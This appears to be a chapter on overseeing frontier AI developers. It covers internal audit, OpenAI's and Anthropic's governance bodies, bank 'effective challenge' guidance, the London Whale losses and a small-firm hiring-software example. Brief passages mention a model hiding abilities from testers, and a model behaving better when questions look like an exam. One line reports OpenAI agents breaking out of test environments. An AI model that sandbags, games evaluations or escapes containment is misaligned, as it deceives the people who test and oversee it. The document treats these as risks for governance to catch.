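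Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could find a fault only after it had affected three releases. More frequent audits would find faults sooner but interrupt researchers more often. Findings about a model also go out of date quickly because people keep discovering new ways round its safeguards, while rules about who can stop a release change slowly. Internal audit is therefore better suited to judging how a company makes release decisions than whether its next model is safe.

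### Schuett's case for internal audit

Schuett argues that internal audit would find weaknesses in risk management that nobody else in an AI company is responsible for finding. Developers may skip a test for a dangerous capability, or run it in a laboratory setting that reveals little about real use. The people who build a model often test it too. A model might also hide an ability from its testers. Auditors could compare the developer's list of tests with those that other companies run, and check whether earlier results had predicted later ones.

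Internal auditors could also check whether a company obeys its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all included commitments to pause if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people who assess the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett proposes that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to see whether the company is complying only superficially. Staff could also bring concerns to the auditors, who are independent of management but can keep sensitive information inside the company.

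He goes too far in suggesting that auditors could oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. An auditor who argued in May that a score of 9 out of 40 was misleading cannot give the board an independent view in September of how well the company handled that score, so the second line should make that argument instead.

Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by more weeks or months. He replies that haste can also be expensive, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see Bard's mistakes at once, and a developer that releases a model with a hidden dangerous ability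 may face no such loss for months.

Senior managers can also capture internal audit. Even without formal power over the chief audit executive, they can influence her through friendships, budgets and hints about her next job. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside auditors and independent red teams.

The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest limit to overcome. Few candidates understand both auditing and frontier AI, so Schuett suggests training auditors in AI and AI governance experts in auditing. In 2023 he could find no frontier developer with an internal audit function, and two years later Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on whether developers followed their safety frameworks. Developers that sell shares to the public will probably set up an internal audit function, since it is standard at listed companies. But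 internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance, and a new team could spend years checking revenue figures before it examined a capability test.

### Evidence on internal audit

The most relevant study is the one mentioned earlier of 37 German multinationals, *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?* (Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues, 2020). The researchers matched business units that internal auditors had examined with similar unaudited units of the same company, and asked the head of each unit how its risk had changed. Managers of audited units reported a greater fall in perceived risk and a greater improvement in performance than managers of unaudited units.

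Comparing units within one company rules out some rival explanations, because a company-wide change, such as the arrival of a cautious chief executive, would affect both units. Suppose one manager's rating of risk fell from 7 to 4 out of 10, while her counterpart's in the other unit fell from 7 to 6. The company-wide change might explain one point of her fall, and the audit or some other difference between the units might explain the other two.

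Apparent improvements after an audit may have other causes. Auditors who follow a risk-based plan choose units that look risky, often after a bad year, and a bad year tends to be followed by a better one with or without an audit. Matching audited units with similar unaudited ones corrects for this only to the extent that researchers could measure how risky the units were beforehand. A manager who has spent three weeks answering auditors' questions may also see improvement because they want to believe the time was worthwhile.

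Perceived risk can even move in the opposite direction from real risk. If auditors tell the head of research that his staff have been using untested models, he will probably feel less safe, although the company can now fix the problem. An incompetent audit that finds nothing would reassure him. The ratings are useful evidence that managers saw some value in being audited, which matters because auditors depend on their cooperation, but the ratings cannot show that the audited units had fewer accidents.

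Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in perceived risk at companies whose audit function had undergone a quality review, and at companies that used internal audit as a training ground for future managers. The second result is surprising given the risk of capture, since a trainee who hopes to run a department may not want to embarrass its current head. Perhaps ambitious people make better auditors, or managers are more comfortable with auditors who will soon be colleagues. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

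Schuett cites other studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better information security. None of this research took place at a frontier developer.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Directors need both good information and the power to act on it. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which controlled the company, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

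Accounts of the dismissal differ. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and even lied to them, according to Schuett, who advises caution because many details were not public. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In March 2024, OpenAI's new board reported that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and concluded that trust had broken down and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security. The reviewers accepted that the directors had the authority to dismiss Altman, but found that his conduct did not require it.

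The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because directors can lose trust in a chief executive over what he tells them about safety processes without believing that any particular product is dangerous. The accounts still differ on how serious his conduct was.

On either account, the directors used their legal power to remove him. The decision did not last, because employees, investors and Microsoft could deprive the company of much of its value. The directors also gave staff almost no evidence for their decision. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. A documented finding might have persuaded some employees, or convinced the directors that they were wrong.

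### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, Sam Altman was a member, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. He left the committee that September, as Morris reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (2024). Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it.

*OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, in Jordan News, reports that the committee has final authority over the release of new models. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, describes the role more vaguely as "governance over safety and security practices" across all of OpenAI. The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, so its members do not answer to the company's executives. An October 2025 agreement with California's attorney general allows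 Kolter to attend the company's board meetings and see the safety information its directors receive. He still sees only what executives choose to bring, unless the committee sends someone to look at the original records.

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, who have no such power over the Foundation. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, which weakens the separation between them. Because the Foundation is a nonprofit, it has no shareholders who could vote out its directors. They answer mainly to one another and to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who spent a year reviewing OpenAI's restructuring before it took effect in 2025.

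In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. But according to the Foundation's own announcement, he is an observer on the company's board, who can listen and ask questions but cannot vote.

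Christiano has shown some independence of mind. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, and stressed that these were subjective estimates. He also wrote that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices.

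Christiano's government job also creates a conflict of interest. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies recruit officials to influence regulation. According to the Foundation, Christiano will take no part in OpenAI matters or model evaluations in his government role. This deals with the conflict, but the government loses one of its best evaluators for that work.

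Outsiders know little about how the committee uses its authority. CNMO's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese report on the appointment, noted that the committee's authority had covered Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release the week before. It added that Kolter had not publicly discussed the recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments. He may still have pressed the company hard in private.

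### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders power over its board rather than directly over its models. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and hold a special share that lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, including Christiano. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chaired the trust when Anthropic filed to go public in 2026. The trustees' later appointments include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

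The trustees can influence a release in several ways, most of them slow. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but would have to elect directors willing to do it. That would take longer than releasing a model, which a company can do in an afternoon. Their most direct power is to approve or refuse certain risk reports, as described earlier. Anthropic's 2023 plan, described in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, also gave the trust a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the business.

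When Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined Anthropic's board, the company announced that trust-appointed directors had become a majority. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, he and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, made up the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing. Neither made his career in AI research, so they need expert help to question a capability test.

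The trust's majority is less secure than it looks. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust Amid Profitability* reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. The seven founders also hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. If the board split three to three over a release, the deciding vote would belong to a director whom both the trustees and the founders had accepted. That director may be sensible, but the founders probably would not accept someone they expected to oppose them.

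The founders and shareholders can also dissolve the trust. The 2023 plan allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (McQue, 2026), an NPR report republished by HeadTopics, described the rule after Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights, so any one founder can block it.

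Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". OpenAI's employees and chief executive formed a similar alliance in 2023. Anthropic's staff hold shares worth an estimated $232 billion, so a long delay could cost them a great deal. The founders may well side with the trustees, since they designed the trust and have warned about these risks for years, but the trust is needed only when they disagree with it.

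### Binding powers for outsiders

Yoshino and Lemos (2026) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that an outside body overseeing an AI company must be able to make binding decisions, because the company can ignore advice. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post on its platforms. They say an oversight body also needs funding that the company cannot withdraw after an unwelcome decision, and should publish its reasons so that the public can criticise them and later decisions can build on them.

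They would give members fixed terms, allow their removal only for good cause, and have them apply standards that the company cannot change for convenience. They find that Anthropic's trust falls short of these criteria. When they wrote in July 2026, its governing agreement was secret and its trustees served one-year terms. Anthropic's share filing has since revealed more about the voting rules, but not why the trustees choose one director over another.

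Yoshino and Lemos have an interest in promoting the model they work in, though they admit it is far from perfect. The Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75 per cent of the recommendations in whole or in part. Meta has agreed to be bound only by the decisions on whether particular posts stay up or come down. Meta can restore a post that the board wrongly orders removed, but a developer cannot undo an attack that its model has made possible, and a mistaken refusal could delay a useful medical tool or security fix for months.

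In 2023, Anthropic defended limits on its trustees' power by arguing that a young company often works best with simple governance, and that new structures are rarely right the first time, so someone must be able to change them. It also did not want the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Outsiders with secure funding and guaranteed terms could be careless or badly wrong about the technology, and they would be hard to replace. Shareholders have the narrower objection that they bear the cost of a refusal they had no vote on. Publishing the reasons for a refusal might also reveal to attackers which safeguards are weak.

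These arguments are good against giving outsiders a general veto but weaker against a narrow one. A company could let an outside panel postpone a release for 30 days if the developer had skipped a test that its own safety framework required. The panel would need access to the test records but would have to make few judgements about the technology, and a mistaken decision would delay the release by a month. The panel could publish its reasons at once and withhold the technical details until the company had fixed the fault.

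## Effective challenge and what makes it effective

A board or an outside panel can examine only a few decisions a year. The rest depend on whether someone inside the company can find fault with a piece of work and get it changed. Bank supervisors call this effective challenge, and they developed the idea for the mathematical models that banks use to approve loans, price investments and measure risk.

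### SR 11-7 and its replacement

The US Federal Reserve issued its *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, letter SR 11-7, in April 2011 jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The guidance defines effective challenge as critical analysis by "objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and bring about changes. Such challenge depends on "a combination of incentives, competence, and influence".

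Suppose an analyst reviewed a bank's mortgage model in 2006. She needed the competence to notice that its data came only from years when house prices rose. She needed an incentive to say so, or at least a bonus that did not shrink when the bank lent less. She also needed enough influence that the head of lending had to change the model or explain his refusal to someone senior. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) says that banks entered the 2008 crisis with models that underestimated how many investments could fall together and had not been independently challenged enough.

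On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with the letter SR 26-2. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the people who challenge a model need appropriate expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and enough organisational standing and influence to get changes made. They should challenge the model throughout its life, starting during development.

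Expertise corresponds closely to competence, and standing to influence, but independence is narrower than incentives. A reviewer who has a separate manager and a fixed salary is independent, but she may have no reason to look hard for faults if she gets no credit for finding them and is blamed for the delay. SR 26-2 still mentions incentives, but only as an example of a possible conflict of interest between developers and validators.

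The agencies also made the new guidance much less demanding. They state that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. SR 11-7 was formally guidance too, but banks treated it as more than advice. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, concluded that it was a rule. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes heavy spending by banks on complying with SR 11-7, and complaints that its application had become more prescriptive than the agencies intended. It also notes that the agencies consider the new text most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, which leaves smaller organisations largely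 to their own judgement.

The agencies also changed their position on model validation, the check that a model works as intended and that its limits are known. In 2011 they expected validators to have no responsibility for the model and no stake in the result. If developers did some of the validation, an independent person had to review it and do further work. In 2026 the agencies wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure".

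A separate department can do a poor review, but outsiders can check reporting lines much more easily than rigour. A bank that merges its validators into the development team can now say that their work is as rigorous as ever, and few outsiders could disprove it. SR 11-7 had a better test of quality, which the Federal Reserve described as critical review by knowledgeable people together with "the actions taken to address issues" they found. An outsider can check those actions without repeating the whole review.

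### Generative and agentic AI

In a footnote to SR 26-2, the agencies exclude from the guidance generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision. They call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. NIST's Playbook recommends that AI developers use effective challenge, but the supervisors who devised the practice have declined to extend it to the systems many of those developers build.

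A contributor to American Banker thinks the agencies were right to stop banks from rigidly applying rules for statistical models to language models, because doing so was slowing careful projects, but wrong not to replace those rules. When several AI agents work on one process, the output of one becomes the input of the next, and a mistake can spread before anyone can tell which model caused it. Under SR 11-7, each model at least had an owner and an independent validator.

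The agencies have since returned to the subject, mostly by asking questions. They said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, that they would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The request was still only planned in June, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report. Examiners were already asking banks in routine inspections how they used AI in lending and sanctions checks, and whether they could switch it off. By October all three agencies were asking how banks limit, monitor and audit AI agents, according to unnamed Reuters sources in Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

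State agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published material for examiners sooner. Pape (2026) reported in September, in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, that the agencies' umbrella group had released a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI.

The OCC followed on 4 November with a framework for its examiners that covers generative and agentic AI. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists its six headings as purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Examiners may consider whether a bank has defined what a system is allowed to do, whether people approve its important decisions, and whether the records are good enough to reconstruct what it did. The OCC says the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks.

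### A challenge from purpose to record

A challenge can follow the same steps for a bank model and a general-purpose AI model, but several steps are harder for the AI model. In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model that can answer questions, write documents and use software. The release paper describes it as an assistant for office work. A reviewer from the risk team has two weeks to examine it.

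She starts with the model's purpose. A bank might say that a model estimates the chance of a borrower defaulting within 12 months, which makes it clear what would count as a failure. She learns very little from the description "an assistant for office work", because people will also ask the model about rashes, divorces and their children's medicine. She asks the developers to list the uses they expect, the uses they forbid and the uses they can foresee but do not advertise. For each important use, they write a claim that a test could disprove. One such claim is that the model gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 100 conversations about doses of medicine.

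Next, the reviewer examines the developers' assumptions that people will ask complete questions in good English and mention the other medicines they take, and that companies building products on the model will leave its safety instructions in place. The reviewer identifies which assumptions would invalidate the claim if false, and concentrates on those.

The evidence is a test of 1,000 questions from pharmacy examinations, in which the model gave 2 dangerous answers, a rate of 0.2 per cent. She reads the answers as well as the summary, and learns that another AI model marked them. A pharmacist re-marks a sample of 100 and finds no serious mistakes.

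An unsafe model may still have a low failure rate, either because it was trained on the examination questions or because it answers more carefully when a question looks like part of an examination. The reviewer therefore writes 300 new questions as tired parents would, with spelling mistakes and the child's weight given three messages late. If the original result reflects how the model behaves in ordinary use, the failure rate should stay near 0.2 per cent. The pharmacist finds 9 dangerous answers, or 3 per cent. Even if the true rate were 1 per cent, fewer than one in 200 such tests would produce 9 or more.

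She names the claim that failed, the conditions, the number of failures and the harm that could follow. She also says she would change her mind if a repeat of the test produced 3 or fewer dangerous answers. If she had written that "concerns remain about medical robustness", the developers could have agreed with her and done nothing.

In their written response, the developers argue that 4 of the 9 answers were merely unhelpful. A second pharmacist, who does not know which side is asking, agrees about 2 of them. That leaves 7, or 2.3 per cent, which is still too many. A reviewer should expect to lose some of these arguments, and developers will soon stop listening to one who never concedes anything.

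The decision belongs to an executive who has authority over the release and did not promise anyone the date. She delays it by eight days while the developers train the model to ask for a child's age and weight, and to send people to a pharmacist when it is unsure. In the repeat test, the model gives 2 dangerous answers. Under SR 26-2, a bank may use a model before validation is complete if the business need is urgent, as long as it tells the people affected about the limitations and considers extra controls. An AI developer with competitors can almost always claim an urgent need, so an executive who grants such an exception should write down why the need is urgent and when the exception will end.

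The record contains the claim, both tests, the disagreement over the 4 answers, the decision and the name of the person who made it. The Federal Reserve says good documentation helps track recommendations, responses and exceptions. The record also lets next year's reviewer see which arguments turned out to be wrong.

Banks can often learn this by back-testing, or comparing a model's forecasts with what later happened. If a model predicted that 2 per cent of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank knows something is wrong. An AI developer rarely finds out whether a parent followed the advice or what happened to the child, but it can still turn its claim into a forecast. Suppose the executive recorded a prediction of fewer than 20 dangerous answers in a random sample of 2,000 of the first month's conversations about doses. If pharmacists then find 60, the claim was wrong, even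 if the company never hears of an injury.

This works for common failures with modest consequences. It is little help with a model that might enable a catastrophic attack, because nobody wants to wait for the outcome, and even 300 trials without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1 per cent. SR 11-7 advised banks that lacked the data for a proper check to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior managers fully and consider restricting the model's use. The Federal Reserve wrote this advice for occasional gaps in the data, but the gap is permanent for the most serious risks of general-purpose AI.

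### Where corrections fail

A flaw survives if nobody finds it, if the person who finds it keeps quiet, or if managers hear about it and do nothing. A simple formula, which is only illustrative, combines the three:

chance of correction = chance found × chance raised once found × chance acted on once raised

Competence mostly affects the chance that reviewers find a flaw, incentives the chance that they raise it, and influence the chance that anyone acts on it. If a company's reviewers find 80 per cent of its flaws and raise 70 per cent of those they find, and the company corrects half of those raised, it corrects only 28 per cent of its flaws.

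Companies often try to improve by buying better tests or hiring more skilled reviewers. If this raises the chance of finding a flaw from 0.8 to 0.95, the company corrects 33 per cent of flaws. If it instead keeps the same tests and gives reviewers enough influence to raise the chance that it acts on their concerns from 0.5 to 0.9, it corrects 50 per cent. Even perfect detection would raise the total only to 35 per cent, because the company would still not act on half of what reviewers raised. The smallest of the three probabilities offers the most room for improvement. At a company with excellent staff and a fixed launch date, that is probably the chance that the company acts on a concern.

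The formula treats the three chances as separate, but people learn from how others respond to them. A reviewer whose last four findings led to no action is less likely to raise a fifth, and may stop looking for flaws. If this lowered the chance of raising a flaw from 0.7 to 0.5, the total would drop from 28 to 20 per cent, with no change in anyone's ability. The formula also leaves out false alarms. Managers act on more of a reviewer's mistakes when she has more influence, so the case for giving her more is strongest when her findings have usually proved right.

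### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The trades came from its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. One trader's positions were so large that rivals called him the London Whale. The bank's own report, published in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee's report, published that March, both describe how a new risk model halved the measured risk of the office's investments while the traders were increasing their positions.

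The model calculated value at risk (VaR), which here meant the loss the unit should expect to exceed on only 5 trading days in 100. In January 2012 both the unit and the bank as a whole exceeded their VaR limits. Executives including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved temporary increases in the limits. The unit told them that a better model would soon bring the figure down. Reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month, and the unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the Senate report.

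The bank had a model review group that was separate from the traders. The bank's own report found that the unit had pressed this group to finish quickly, and that the reviewers may have been more willing to overlook operational problems as a result. The analyst who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and had asked for more help than he got. The reviewers compared the model's results with actual profits and losses on only some of the days in a short period. The unit said it lacked the data for more, and the reviewers did not object.

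The model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied figures from one to the next by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. Every change therefore looked half as large as it was. A rise from 100 to 110, for example, came out as 4.8 per cent instead of 9.5 per cent. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports the bank's conclusion that the error lowered VaR. The new model also used a different method, so the error may not explain the whole fall.

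The reviewers noticed that the manual spreadsheets were prone to error. They approved the model on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculation, but the unit never finished doing so. In the terms of the formula, the reviewers found and raised part of the problem but did not require a correction before approving the model.

They had not seriously tested another explanation for the result. A 50 per cent fall in measured risk might have meant that the old model overstated risk, as the unit believed, or that the new one was wrong. Running both models on the same positions for a few weeks and investigating the difference would have helped to show which. When the bank returned to the old model in May, it restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

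A correct VaR figure might not have prevented the loss. The Senate report counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. Another of the bank's measures indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and the unit's senior risk officer dismissed the result as "garbage". The estimate proved close to the actual loss, partly by coincidence, but he had no good reason to reject it before finding out how the model had produced it. The subcommittee also criticised the OCC for failing to investigate the breaches and the change of model.

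The unit's valuation control group, which was supposed to verify the prices that traders put on their positions, was ineffective too, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and told investors in its quarterly report that its disclosure controls had been effective. The loss roughly tripled in the following months.

The two reports disagree about motive. The bank described a failure of judgement and supervision. In its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012), presented that July, JPMorgan Chase called the unit's judgement, execution and escalation "poor" and admitted that scrutiny had not kept pace with the unit's activities. The subcommittee thought that the unit had used the new model to get back under its limit and trade more, and that the bank had misled investors and regulators. JPMorgan replied that its senior managers had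 acted in good faith.

The bank's account has its own weakness, because an executive who worked for Dimon led the inquiry. Gandel (2013) pointed out in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review* that the report's views on Dimon were "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The report did not completely exonerate him, since it said he could have better tested what his staff told him.

SR 11-7 was nine months old when the unit brought in its model, and the bank already had separate reviewers. This supports the agencies' later view that organisational structure does not make a review rigorous. But according to Orrick, the guidance that the agencies dropped in 2026 included detailed passages on back-testing VaR, running models in parallel and verifying computer code, the checks the reviewers most needed. SR 26-2 also excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic from its definition of a model.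 A VaR model would still count, because it rests on statistical theory, but a bank that lists its spreadsheets separately could overlook the one containing the mistake.

### Real and ritual challenge

Sceptics say that challenge tends to become a ritual in which reviewers ask their questions, developers give the expected answers and the release goes ahead as planned. A contributor to American Banker points out that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit, yet both collapsed in accounting scandals. *A Risk Challenge Culture*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, describes organisations where risk governance exists "in name only" and directors lack risk training and receive overly optimistic reports.

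Supervisors can make this worse by asking for proof of challenge. EY's *How financial services boards provide effective challenge* says that regulators increasingly expect boards to document their challenges to management, but that most real challenge in a boardroom is hard to observe and poorly recorded. A director may talk an executive out of a bad plan by phone, and the minutes will show only that everyone approved the revised version. Another board may script stern questions and answers for the minutes, and an examiner who relies on those minutes will judge it the more effective board.

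A better sign of effective challenge is a difference between what people proposed before a review and what they did after it. If a company has reviewed 20 releases and never delayed one, narrowed its use or added a safeguard, its reviewers probably have little influence. However, developers who expect a hard review may have fixed the faults beforehand, and earlier drafts and test results would show whether they did. A high number of changes can also mislead, because a manager may leave in an obvious fault so that reviewers find it, feel useful and miss a more serious one.

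How a finding was closed is harder to fake. In the dosing case, the finding closed when a repeat test produced 2 dangerous answers. If it had closed with a note that the team was "comfortable with the residual risk", someone should have asked who on the team was comfortable, and on what evidence. It also helps to check when reviewers received the test records, because reviewers who get them the afternoon before a launch can do little except approve. Experiments on dissent also suggest that colleagues discount objections from someone whose role is to object.

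A company could also test its reviewers directly by planting known faults in a practice release. Suppose it plants 10. The reviewers find 8 but report only 5, and the managers, who do not know about the exercise, order corrections for 2. The company would learn that its reviewers left out 3 of the faults they found, and that its managers left 3 of the 5 reported faults uncorrected. Ten faults are too few for precise estimates, and reviewers will be more willing than usual to report faults if they suspect a test.

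## Effective challenge in small firms

A company of thirty people may have nobody who can review its model independently. Perhaps five of its staff understand the model well, and all five helped to build it. If the founder moves one of them into a risk role, development loses a fifth of its experts, and the new risk officer spends her first months reviewing her own work. Hiring two risk officers and an internal auditor at $150,000 each would cost $450,000 a year, which is 11 per cent of revenue at a company earning $4 million, and they might have three releases to review in that time.

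A small company can still assign a reviewer who did not build the system, give her time to examine it, and let her delay its release. A right to delay is easier to grant than a veto because the company loses only two weeks if the reviewer is wrong. A founder can therefore give this right to a fairly junior engineer without handing her control of the business.

### How guidance scales with size

US bank supervisors aimed SR 26-2 mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and assumed that smaller banks had internal practices suited to their size. The Federal Reserve makes an exception for smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. At a bank of any size, a model with little influence on important decisions may only need to be listed and checked occasionally to make sure its use has not grown.

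In October 2025 the OCC relaxed its position on model validation for community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets. The 2011 guidance had called it good practice to validate every model at some fixed interval. Some people took this to mean every year, and even small banks with simple models paid for full annual validations or set up in-house modelling teams. The OCC said that it did not require annual validation, and promised not to criticise a community bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, provided the bank had reasonably matched the work to its risks. The change saves money for a bank with a few simple models, but makes it harder for an examiner to object when a bank postpones an awkward review.

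The European Union has gone further in adapting the separation of duties to small AI developers. Its code of practice is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The chapter would not normally cover a start-up that pays to use one of those companies' models.

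*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, in a chapter drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), describes how a large developer can show that it has assigned responsibility properly. A board committee oversees risk, an executive who does not run research or product development monitors it, and someone with the support of internal audit provides assurance. A small company can give the oversight to one director, name one executive to do the monitoring, and have its board assess the process periodically. For small companies, the chapter does not repeat the rule that the monitoring executive must stay out of research and product development. The wording therefore leaves room for a founder to claim that he can monitor his own product, though that would be a poor reading, because signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose.

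Small companies may also give less detail in their reports to the EU's AI Office, to the extent their size makes this necessary, according to the copy of the code in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025). While the code was in draft, ACT, an industry group, argued that small firms also needed predictable timetables and clear documentation requirements from the AI Office.

The drafters relaxed the rules on testing much less. They consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most tests of serious risks, whatever the developer's size. Small developers also need outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already judged safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. They can ask the AI Office for help. The difference is sensible because a small company has fewer people to fill posts and write reports, but its model is no easier to test.

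EU law counts a company as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and stays within certain financial limits. In July 2026 the EU decided to extend some of the AI Act's concessions to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that these companies face similar administrative burdens. Headcount is a fair measure of that burden, but it is little help in judging how much harm a company's product could do.

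### A 25-person company that screens job applicants

In this invented example, a company of 25 people sells software that scores job applications and recommends the best ones to recruiters. Its 60 customers receive 900,000 applications a year. The founder is the chief executive and wrote the scoring method, which runs on a language model rented from a large developer. An outside director, who used to run a personnel department, owns no shares and earns a fixed fee. The company requires a challenge to three decisions.

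| Decision | Who challenges it | What goes in the log | If the founder disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The head of customer support, a former recruiter | Purpose, data, forbidden uses and rejected alternatives | He decides and writes down his reason |
| Release | An engineer who did not work on the scoring | The claim, the test results and her objections | She can delay for 15 working days, and the outside director hears his appeal |
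| Change of rented model | The same engineer, with an outside specialist if needed | Results from the old and new versions on the same applications | The outside director decides, and the founder records a forecast |

At the design stage, the founder wants to train the software on employers' past hiring decisions. The head of customer support objects that it would learn recruiters' past preferences, including any unfair ones. She suggests scoring applicants against the written requirements of each job instead. The founder agrees, and the change takes only a few days because the project is in its second month.

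Before release, the team tests the software on 2,000 old applications, half from women and half from men. The software recommends 400 men and 300 women, so the rate for women is 75 per cent of the rate for men. The minimum in the log is 80 per cent, a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978. NIST says a rule has a "disparate impact" if it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group.

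The founder says that the men in the sample had more relevant experience, which may be true. To check for another cause, the engineer adds a 14-month career break to each of 400 recommended applications and changes nothing else. The software now rejects 88 of them. Career breaks therefore count against applicants with otherwise identical experience, and more women than men take time off to look after children.

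She delays the release. The founder appeals because his largest customer is waiting and, he says, employers care about career breaks. The outside director reads the log, hears both of them for an hour and upholds the delay because none of the written job requirements mentions career breaks. The engineers replace employment dates with total years of experience. In the repeat test, the software recommends 340 women and 390 men, a ratio of 87 per cent. The company launches nine working days late.

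The same check for disabled applicants would probably require health data, which European law protects strictly. Under the amended AI Act, companies may process such data in exceptional cases, with safeguards, to find and correct bias. This permission now covers companies that use high-risk AI systems as well as those that build them.

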